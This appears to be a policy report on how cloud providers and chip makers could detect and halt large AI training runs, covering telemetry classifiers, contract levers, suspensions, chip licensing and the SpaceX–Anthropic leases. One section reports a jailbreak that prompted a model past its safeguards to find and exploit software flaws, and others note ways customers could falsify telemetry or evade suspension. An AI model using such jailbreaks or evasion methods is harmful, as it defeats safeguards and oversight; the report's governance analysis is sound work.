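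*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. In 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work as training. Training is physically hard to hide because it takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same text. But accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest kinds of disguised training that weren't in the classifier's training data.

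A 3 per cent false alarm rate would be a serious nuisance across a whole cloud, where 10,000 inference jobs would produce 300 false alarms. It matters less with one large customer, because the provider can watch the same machines for weeks and random errors tend to average out. A bigger gap in the evidence is that no test used more than eight chips, although training spread over several chips proved easier to detect than training on one.

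Software on the machine collects these readings, so a customer that fully controls the machine could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured from outside instead, with a probe clamped around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI computing apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the weights.

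Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to check a customer's declaration of its workload. He made a reference recording of the current that an H200 drew during permitted work (inference and idling), then flagged anything that looked different. The method caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training. In continuous monitoring it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the model had only 168 million weights, far fewer than a frontier model has. The monitor can also miss hidden training, with no warning sign, if the customer was already training during the reference recording.

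A check like Kimpson's would suit a contract that allowed only inference. When a developer openly rents compute for training as well, even a perfect classifier would mostly confirm what the provider already knows, which is that the developer is training models. It would still let the provider count only the chip-hours that went into training.

### What the customer discloses

To learn more, a provider has to rely on what the customer agrees to reveal. A contract could require a developer to declare each large run, explain its purpose and hand over the results of safety tests. Heim and colleagues suggest comparing these declarations with the technical records and following up when the classification is in doubt.

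*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a stricter version for agreements between governments. A data centre's operator records what its chips have done, and an inspector checks the record, partly by re-running some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. If the record accounts for nearly all the chip-hours, too few remain for a large undeclared training run.

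Either method would improve on present practice. Ansari notes that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on developers' own reports of their compute use, with no independent technical check.

A customer might also be able to prove facts about its model without handing it over. Some recent chips, including the H100, have a protected mode that hides running software from the machine's owner but lets others verify what ran. A developer could use this mode to show that it ran a particular safety test on a particular model and got a particular result. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered such methods still unproven in commercial use. The provider would also have to judge whether the test was any good, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing AI models as being in its early stages.

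### Work at other providers

A provider's records cover only its own data centres. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, so if SpaceX counted 10²⁶ FLOP on its machines, Anthropic might have performed several times as much elsewhere, on the same model or on others. A run could also start at one provider and finish at another, which would count only the last part.

Newer methods have made it more feasible to split a single training run between distant sites, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the developers of the model INTELLECT-1 trained it over the internet, synchronising the machines only once every 38 minutes. A provider can see how much data leaves its site and which internet addresses receive it. This might suggest that other machines are taking part, but the provider can't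 see how much work they are doing.

For this reason, Egan and Heim propose that providers share records, so that they could recognize when several moderate rentals belong to one large customer. Competition law is an obstacle because it can restrict what competitors tell each other. The US authorities have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing warnings about cyberattacks would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Egan and Heim want similar guidance for compute. They also point to private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

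Shared records would still have gaps. Rahman and Tajdari note that catching a training run split between providers depends on each provider correctly classifying the work on its own machines. Developers that train on their own chips aren't anyone's customers, so the records would omit Google's training of Gemini and SpaceX's training of Grok unless those companies counted their own use. Egan and Heim think a scheme might eventually require them to do so.

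### Why a large run need not be a dangerous one

A provider that knew the exact size of every training run would still know little about how dangerous each one was. Size was a better guide to danger when developers used most of their training compute for one long stage of reading text. They now use a growing share for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns by attempting tasks. Much of this stage is inference, because the model has to produce the attempts, so it may be harder to recognise as training. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded models being fine-tuned on text, so their accuracy may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

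Developers also get better results from a finished model by using more inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a model can do more if it reasons for longer, tries a problem many times, or has tools and a lasting memory. In one example, an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ when it can make repeated attempts. A provider that investigated only the larger training run could miss an equally capable system.

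A provider's records also don't show the precautions that Amodei thinks determine the risk. Two developers could carry out training runs of the same size with almost identical bills, power use and network traffic, even if only one of them took those precautions.

### Confidentiality between competitors

To tell those two developers apart, a provider would have to inspect their work, and cloud companies promise not to. Heim and colleagues report that providers don't open customer data without permission unless they have to do so to keep the machines running or to comply with the law. Privacy is also a selling point, and according to Egan and Heim, some providers design services so that they technically can't look at a customer's data.

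Customers have more to fear when the provider also trains its own models. Records like those Jiang and colleagues used could show a competitor how a developer divides its model among chips and how long each training step takes. The number of chips and the date they started running could help the competitor guess when the developer's next model is due. SpaceX could use this information to train Grok more efficiently, while a company that only runs data centres would have little use for it.

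Closer monitoring increases the danger of leaks. Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine readings as privacy-preserving because the classifier doesn't access the customer's code or data. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the design of a neural network, and even its weights, from physical measurements of chips. A developer renting machines from a competitor would have good reason to refuse to let the competitor attach a fast probe to them.

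An independent evaluator could reduce this conflict. The contract could let the evaluator examine the run and tell the provider only whether the run met safety conditions. Amodei favours giving outside evaluators permanent access to developers' work, so Anthropic might accept such a term. The provider would learn much less about its competitor's methods. However, it would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and the two companies would need to agree on the conditions before the run began.

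## By what means could a provider slow or stop a training run?

A cloud provider can stop a training run within minutes, because the machines are in its own buildings and it controls their power and network connections. Cutting either would often stop a lot of other work as well. More selective methods mostly depend on terms the customer accepted before the run began. Chip suppliers have fewer options. Nvidia can choose who gets its next chips, but it says it has no way to switch off the ones it has sold.

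| Lever | Who has to act | How soon it affects a run | What else it affects | Can the provider reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a new contract | Either kind of provider, alone | Months, and only future runs | All the customer's growth | Yes, until another customer takes the capacity |
| Safety conditions and audits | Provider, customer and usually an outside evaluator | At the next agreed test | Very little | Yes |
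| Delaying or capping capacity | Either kind of provider, if the contract allows | Weeks to months | Other work planned for that capacity | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Raising the price | Provider, usually at renewal | Months, if at all | Inference, unless only training costs more | Yes |
| Suspension under acceptable-use terms | Cloud provider | Minutes after the decision | Inference in the same account or cluster | Yes, if it keeps the customer's data |
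| Termination | Cloud provider | After the notice period | Everything at the site, including inference | Only while the machines are free |
| Reporting to the government | Provider, then officials | Unpredictable | Whatever officials decide | No |

### Terms set before a run begins

The simplest way for a provider to slow or stop a training run is to refuse a new contract. When compute is scarce, the provider loses little money by refusing, because another buyer will take the capacity. The customer therefore has good reason to believe a threat to refuse. The customer's current users lose nothing. But providers often sign contracts for large sites long before anyone knows what the developer will train there, and a refusal blocks everything the developer might have done with the capacity, safe or not.

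The US government has started to require such refusals for one group of customers. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 as a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from clusters that could train advanced models. However, the rule selects customers by nationality rather than by how carefully they train.

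Safety conditions can be much more precise. Suppose a contract lets a developer use 100,000 chips for a 90-day run, provided that an outside evaluator tests a saved copy of the model after each quarter of the planned compute. The first test comes after about 22 days, and training continues while the evaluator works. If the result is bad, the developer must pause training until it fixes the problem, and the provider may suspend the cluster if it doesn't pause. The developer loses only the time it spends paused and can use the chips for inference meanwhile, so its users may not notice.

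Getting a developer to agree is the hard part, and a provider has the most bargaining power just before the developer signs, especially if the provider is offering something scarce. Nvidia has used this power to make its buyers accept monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that cloud companies in the region must now join Nvidia's chip-tracking programme, Fleet Intelligence, to become official partners, which gives them preferred access to its chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports a broader requirement that covers specialist cloud companies anywhere outside the United States.

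Nvidia's request that buyers report where its chips are is fairly good evidence that a dominant supplier can attach conditions to access. It is weaker evidence about conditions on training, because Nvidia asked only about location, and did so while Congress was pressing it to stop smuggling. TechRadar notes that the company hasn't disclosed any penalty for buyers who fail to comply.

A provider can also deliver capacity late or limit how much a customer may use. Data centres often open behind schedule, so a provider could delay one without revealing why. A delay with a hidden motive would slow the developer but couldn't persuade it to train more carefully, because the developer wouldn't know what the provider wanted.

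A cloud provider may be able to limit traffic between groups of chips as well as the number of chips a customer can use. A small group can answer a user's request, so limiting traffic between groups could slow a large training run without affecting most inference. It would have less effect on reinforcement learning or on training spread over the internet, like INTELLECT-1's, because both need such traffic less often.

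Raising the price looks like the weakest way for a provider to slow or stop a large developer's training run. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips cost $432 million for 90 days, and doubling the rent adds another $432 million. That might stop a small company, but Anthropic, with commitments of almost $900 billion, would probably not give up its next model over it. A contract may also fix the price until renewal. Because the provider earns more from a surcharge, the customer would have trouble telling a safety measure from an ordinary price rise.

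### Suspension under acceptable-use terms

A cloud provider's acceptable-use terms list what customers may not do with its machines, such as attacking other people's computers. The terms usually allow the provider to suspend, with little or no notice, a customer who breaks them. A suspended developer can later resume a training run from its last saved copy if the provider leaves the stored data alone.

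A dangerous training run doesn't fit these terms well. An unfinished model has usually harmed nobody, and its developer breaks no rule by training it unless the rules cover training. Heim and colleagues give three examples of what a provider could do as an enforcer: restrict a developer that lacks a required licence, refuse to host a model that breaks the rules, and disable an uncontrollable system, such as one that spreads like a computer worm. Only the last could justify an emergency suspension without a licensing system, and by then the dangerous behaviour would already have started.

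Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military gives some idea of how a suspension works in practice. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian published an investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, which reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process huge numbers of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Microsoft announced a review on 15 August and brought in an outside law firm. On 25 September its president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense.

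Microsoft reviewed its own financial statements, emails and messages, not the ministry's data, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Blocks Some Azure and AI Services for Israel’s Defense Ministry*. These records supported parts of the Guardian's story, showing that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services, ComplexDiscovery reports. They did not show what was in the storage. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*.

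A provider worried about training might likewise depend on a journalist or an employee of the developer to learn that a run was dangerous.

Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services, according to *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report* (Crouse, 2025). Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups asked the company to suspend all business that contributed to abuses. In *Microsoft’s decision to cut cloud access to IDF a double-edged sword*, Albergotti (2025) thought the decision satisfied nobody and could later hurt Microsoft.

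The case concerned stored phone calls and the use of finished AI services, not a training run or a customer that competed with Microsoft in developing models. It still suggests that a large provider will act against an important customer under enough public pressure, and that most of the delay comes from finding out what happened. The suspension came fifty days after the Guardian's article. A 90-day training run that began the day the article appeared would have been more than half finished by the suspension.

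### Termination and the customer's users

Termination can be easier to justify than suspension because some contracts let either side leave without proving misconduct, but the notice period makes it slow. If Musk carried out his threat and SpaceX gave its 90 days' notice on the first day of a 90-day run, Anthropic could finish the run as the notice expired. Termination would threaten Anthropic's next run and might encourage the company to hurry the current one.

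Ending a contract can also be hard to undo. In April 2026 a landlord in Malaysia ended the data-centre contract of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that is under investigation for suspected chip smuggling and denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware reports that the landlord gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. A developer that lost a site and then fixed its safety problem could find that another customer had already taken the site.

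Ending a contract or suspending a whole site also stops any inference running there, which makes the threat more damaging but less credible. A developer might reasonably doubt that its provider would interrupt businesses and ordinary users over a training run whose danger is uncertain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have another reason to hesitate, because they sell Claude to their own cloud customers, some of whom would lose access. Even a small chance of losing a third of its compute could make a developer more careful, but a provider can't credibly threaten to shut down a whole site every time the developer leaves a question unanswered.

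A developer that feared suspension could run inference on the same machines as training, so that its provider couldn't stop one without the other. To prevent this, the provider could require by contract that every large training run use a separate cluster and a separate account. It could then suspend the run alone, much as Microsoft disabled some subscriptions and left others active. The developer might still move chips from serving users to training to replace the ones it had lost, but that would be its own decision.

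### Reporting a customer to the government

A provider with no contractual right to intervene can still tell the authorities what it knows. Heim and colleagues point out that the law already requires cloud companies to report child sexual abuse material. An executive order from President Biden, since revoked, would also have required American providers to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. Reporting doesn't require a large market share, so even a small supplier, or a company that supplies no compute, can do it.

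In June 2026 Amazon's warnings about an Anthropic model led to a government order within about a day. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with extra safeguards for general use. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners for defensive work because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and has invested at least $13 billion in the company, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards.

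*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw first. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials on a call scheduled for another matter. They suggested he speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, telling Bessent he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report. It adds that at least five other companies also called.

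The next day the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including US residents and its own employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

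Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened that Friday. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw them. Another person, familiar with the government's thinking, blamed the company for dismissing the flaw as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

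Officials and Anthropic also disagree about the danger. Officials told Anthropic that the jailbreak gave users dangerous hacking abilities. They didn't consider other companies' models a comparable threat, because none had reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in later tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report.

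The published evidence on this flaw favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. But officials had other concerns. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan describe. Amazon's warning may have triggered a decision the government was already close to making.

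Anthropic then trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned more gradually, starting with some American organisations.

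This episode concerned the use of finished models, not a training run. Amazon found the flaw by testing a product on sale to the public, so hosting Anthropic gave it no special advantage. Amazon would have had no such product to test during training. An order like this could still slow training indirectly, because many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals, who couldn't easily work on a model they weren't allowed to use.

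A provider that reports a customer also loses control of what follows. It is unclear whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls, and Amazon could not withdraw the order once officials had issued it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". A report that leads to such an order could do too much, by taking a product away from millions of users, or very little, if a court cancels the order.

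### Location checks, licences and off switches in chips

Some researchers want to give chip suppliers some control over the chips they have sold. They propose hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip that report on or limit its use. The main proposals are location checks, licences that expire and remote disabling.

A location check times a chip's reply to a server at a known place, as Nvidia's tracking software does. In a secure version, the server sends a random number and the chip signs it with a secret key, which proves that no other machine is answering. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

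The technology for tracking AI chips largely exists. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions demonstrations on Nvidia's H100. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence relies on software that the chips' owner installs, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold. The software only monitors chips, and Nvidia couldn't turn off any smuggled ones it found this way, according to Tom's Hardware.

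A licence that expires would give a supplier much more control. Ansari describes several designs, and in one of them, by Petrie, small security circuits inside the chip control whether it can run:

1. The circuit produces a random number, so that nobody can use an old licence again.
2. Whoever controls the licences signs a new one for that number, with an allowance of computation.
3. The circuit checks the signature against a key stored permanently in the chip.
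4. Each computation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the circuit stops essential parts of the chip until it receives another licence.

Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. A second design puts a separate guard processor in a tamper-proof case, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the chip. This is easier to protect but might slow the chip down. The cheapest approach would adapt the H100's existing counters, but Ansari considers it the least secure, because engineers built those counters to find faults and a determined owner could interfere with them.

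None of the licensing designs is ready. As of April 2026, Ansari listed them among mechanisms that still need research and development, and cited a review that found no working prototypes. He also quoted an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such a system and another four years to get it into enough chips, or five and a half to eight years in all. The second stage could be shorter if global compute keeps growing as fast as it has, since new chips would soon make up most of the world's compute.

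Even a working licence would be a crude way to stop a particular run. It could limit the number of operations a chip performed, but it couldn't be used to tell whether a model was safe. In the simplest version, the chip would stop running models for users as well as training them. A licence would be better suited to enforcing a rule that very large runs need permission than to suddenly stopping one of them.

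Remote disabling could work in two ways. The supplier could send the chip a command to stop, although the owner might block it by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Or the supplier could refuse to renew an expiring licence, and the chip would stop on its own once it had used up the licence's allowance. The second method is harder to evade but relies on licensing technology that nobody has yet built.

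Nvidia opposes building backdoors or kill switches into its chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, it argues that hackers could use a built-in off switch against everything that runs on those chips, including medical scanners and air-traffic systems. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. The company also says that customers would stop trusting American technology. It rejects the comparison with phones that their owners can erase remotely, because that feature is optional software that the user controls.

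These objections are stronger against a secret switch in every GPU than against a licence that the supplier discloses, that the buyer accepts, and that applies only to chips for large AI data centres. Hospitals and air-traffic systems could keep using chips that need no licence. The security risk would remain, because an attacker who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and one who disabled the licensing servers for long enough could stop many data centres at once. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in opposing such a licence, since buyers might prefer a competitor's chips if Nvidia could turn off the ones it sold.

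### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring checks on where exported chips go, but not to requiring a way to disable them. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to keep them from reaching countries such as China.

As of early December 2026, the bill is not yet law. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to put it in the final version. He was the last lawmaker whose approval its supporters needed, according to Eastland.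 Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

The checks need not involve new hardware. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept regular inspections at the buyer's site, or certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, as alternatives to timing signals. The bill also may not be interpreted as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

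An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking chips was untested and perhaps impossible. But Eastland reports that Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement for foreign cloud companies the same week Scott agreed to include the bill. The bill and Nvidia's requirement apply only to chips outside the United States, so neither would give Nvidia a new way to stop a training run at SpaceX's site near Memphis or Amazon's in Indiana.

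## What do SpaceX's leases to Anthropic show?

SpaceX has rented data-centre capacity to Anthropic since May 2026, and Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, has said he would take it back if Anthropic did serious harm. He hasn't done so, and by mid-November there was no report of either company giving notice, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). The terms the companies have made public let SpaceX leave for any reason after a fixed initial period, and they don't mention harm.

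### How Anthropic became a tenant

SpaceX and Anthropic looked like unlikely partners in early 2026. On 12 February, after Anthropic announced it had raised $30 billion, Musk wrote on X that its AI hated white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

But each had something the other needed. SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, that month, along with its Colossus data centre. Colossus had used less than half its computing capacity during 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times. Anthropic was short of capacity, and its heaviest users kept hitting Claude's usage limits.

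On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would lease all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk wrote that he had spent time with Anthropic's senior leaders and was "impressed", according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. Two weeks later Anthropic added newer chips in Colossus 2. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its share sale in June, puts the total at about 325,000 chips, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.

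The companies kept enlarging the deal until October. Anthropic's prospectus puts the spending at "up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which should be in December 2026.

### What Musk has said about ending the leases

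Musk attached a condition almost from the start, writing in May that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, as the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reported.

On 28 May he gave a different reason for wanting the capacity back. He wrote that if compute became very scarce, "we might need it back at some point", according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. He also wrote that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years and that the short term was SpaceX's idea, and he promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp".

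In July a user on X claimed that SpaceX now had a model to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and that Musk could cripple Anthropic by ending the lease. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Admits He Was 'Wrong' About Anthropic* reports that Musk replied, "I would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly." He said that Tesla had opened its patents and charging network to competitors, and that SpaceX launches rival companies' satellites without raising the price. He also admitted he had been wrong about Anthropic, which he now called the leader in AI.

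On 8 November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested on a podcast that SpaceX could use the exit clause to raise the rent. If new data centres became harder to build, he said, SpaceX could cancel the contract and offer Anthropic a new one at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. Musk replied that the clause works in both directions, since SpaceX would lose revenue if compute became plentiful and cheap, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (凤凰网, 2026).

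Three days later, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts circulated on X. According to the summary, Anthropic would not extend the SpaceX contract beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, Infobae reports.

On 18 November, the evening before Anthropic's shares began trading, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Musk at The New York Times' DealBook Summit. Musk thought Anthropic was unlikely to leave. He also returned to his condition from May, saying he would end the contracts "if I feel Anthropic is doing something really terrible for the world", as quoted by Asianet Newsable.

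It's hard to reconcile the July promise with the threats in May and November, because taking away enough compute to stop a dangerous training run would hurt Anthropic badly. The statements would be consistent if Musk meant to end the leases slowly, with the off-ramp he promised. SpaceX would then stop contributing to work he thought harmful, but Anthropic would have time to move that work elsewhere. Or the July promise may have covered only commercial disputes, since he was answering a suggestion that he sabotage a competitor. His published remarks don't settle which he meant.

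### What the filings say

The written terms have changed several times since May.

| Document | Anthropic's payments | Who may end the agreements |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's first prospectus, 20 May | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | Either party, on 90 days' notice |
| SpaceX's amended prospectus, June | The same | Either party, on 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| Anthropic's confidential prospectus, reported in September | Up to $84.5 billion through 2029 | "Largely cancelable" on 90 days' notice |
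| Anthropic's public prospectus, October and November | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029, reaching $3.1 billion a month | Either party, on 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

SpaceX's filings state that either SpaceX or the customer can end the agreements. The original version, which the software developer Simon Willison copied onto his blog (Willison (2026)), reads: "The agreements may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice." Some press accounts give the impression that only the customer can leave. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) mentions Anthropic's right to cancel but not SpaceX's, and IBTimes UK writes of exit routes for "the customers".

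SpaceX added the words "after the initial three-month period" to its filing on 1 June, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. A few days earlier, Musk had described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice "thereafter", which taken literally means at least nine months. IBTimes UK adds the filing's three months to the 90 days' notice and gets six months, which is probably what Musk meant by 180 days.

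None of these documents, as SpaceX published them or the press has described them, mentions a harm clause. SpaceX's amended prospectus covers the price, the number of chips, the notice period and Anthropic's ownership of its models and data. In it, SpaceX says the arrangement brings in money from spare capacity while "still permitting reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives". That matches what Musk wrote on 28 May about needing the compute back. A prospectus only summarises a contract, so the agreements may contain acceptable-use rules like those of other cloud providers. But Musk doesn't need a harm clause to carry out his threat, because SpaceX can give notice without giving a reason once the initial periods end.

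But it can't do so quickly. Suppose Musk had decided on the day of the DealBook interview that Anthropic was doing something terrible. If SpaceX had to wait for the initial periods to end before giving notice, the first agreement would end in late April 2027 and the second in late June, by Infobae's calculation. A 90-day training run started on the day of the interview would be over by mid-February. SpaceX could act sooner only if Anthropic had broken the contract or SpaceX was willing to break it.

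These exit rights are still unusually generous. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, Anthropic has promised at least $111.1 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $31.4 billion to Microsoft by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can cancel the Microsoft deal only if Microsoft seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. Neither side can cancel Anthropic's equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom unless there is a default.

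By contrast, if Anthropic or SpaceX gave notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic would pay SpaceX at most about $22 billion from December 2026 to the end of June 2027 (seven months at $3.1 billion a month). That is less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion ceiling.

### What Anthropic uses the machines for

The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic initially planned to use the SpaceX machines mainly for inference for Claude subscribers, while SpaceX moved its own training to Colossus 2. HotHardware reports that Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding tool, Claude Code, and stopped lowering them at busy times.

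If Anthropic still uses Colossus 1 that way, closing it would first affect people who use Claude. It would not immediately stop any training run, but training could suffer later. Suppose Anthropic has 100 units of compute, with 30 at SpaceX serving users and 70 elsewhere for training and research. If it loses the 30 and moves 30 of the others to keep serving its users, it has 40 left for training and research, a cut of 43 per cent. If it turns users away instead, its training continues as before.

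Anthropic would have a strong commercial reason to keep serving its paying users. In the first half of 2026, it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If SpaceX withdrew inference capacity, Anthropic might therefore serve those users with compute meant for training. That would slow training, but Anthropic would decide by how much and which projects to delay.

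The description from May may also be out of date. Serving paying customers cost Anthropic $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $0.4 billion a month. By December it expects to pay SpaceX nearly eight times that amount each month. The cost of serving customers had grown only about 2.3-fold over the previous year, so it is unlikely to grow nearly eightfold in six months, even though Anthropic's revenue is growing much faster. Unless it does, Anthropic must be using some of the newer SpaceX capacity for training, research or internal work. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that compute, so an outsider can't tell how much of its training now depends on SpaceX.

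### Who depends on whom

SpaceX reported that 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from one customer, which it called "Customer B". Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. The share could rise, because Anthropic wasn't yet paying the full $3.1 billion a month. The full rate comes to $9.3 billion a quarter, about twice SpaceX's total revenue in the first quarter of the year ($4.7 billion).

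The lease income matters more because SpaceX's own AI business has struggled. The AI division had an operating loss of about $2.5 billion in the first quarter, on revenue of $818 million. The New York Times reported that in August Musk temporarily renamed an internal chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He reportedly told staff that revenue per chip mattered more than scores on performance tests, and that anyone wasting chips could be fired immediately. In November the division's president, Mike Nicolls, told employees that the company was falling behind Anthropic. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, told the newspaper that SpaceX makes far more from renting out compute than from Grok.

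The August message was an internal jibe, possibly meant to shame the engineers into working harder, and shouldn't be read as a considered strategy. The revenue figures are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. A company that had given up on competing would have less reason to sabotage Anthropic and more reason to overlook what its best customer was doing.

Google is SpaceX's other very large tenant. According to Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, it pays $920 million a month under a contract that runs from October 2026 to June 2029, and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. Cape Fear Advisors reads SpaceX's filing as also allowing Google to cancel, or to take fewer chips for a lower fee, if SpaceX missed a delivery date in September. Musk says Google wants more capacity, so SpaceX might have another tenant for some of the machines if he carried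 out his threat to Anthropic. But Google pays less than a third of what Anthropic will pay at full delivery.

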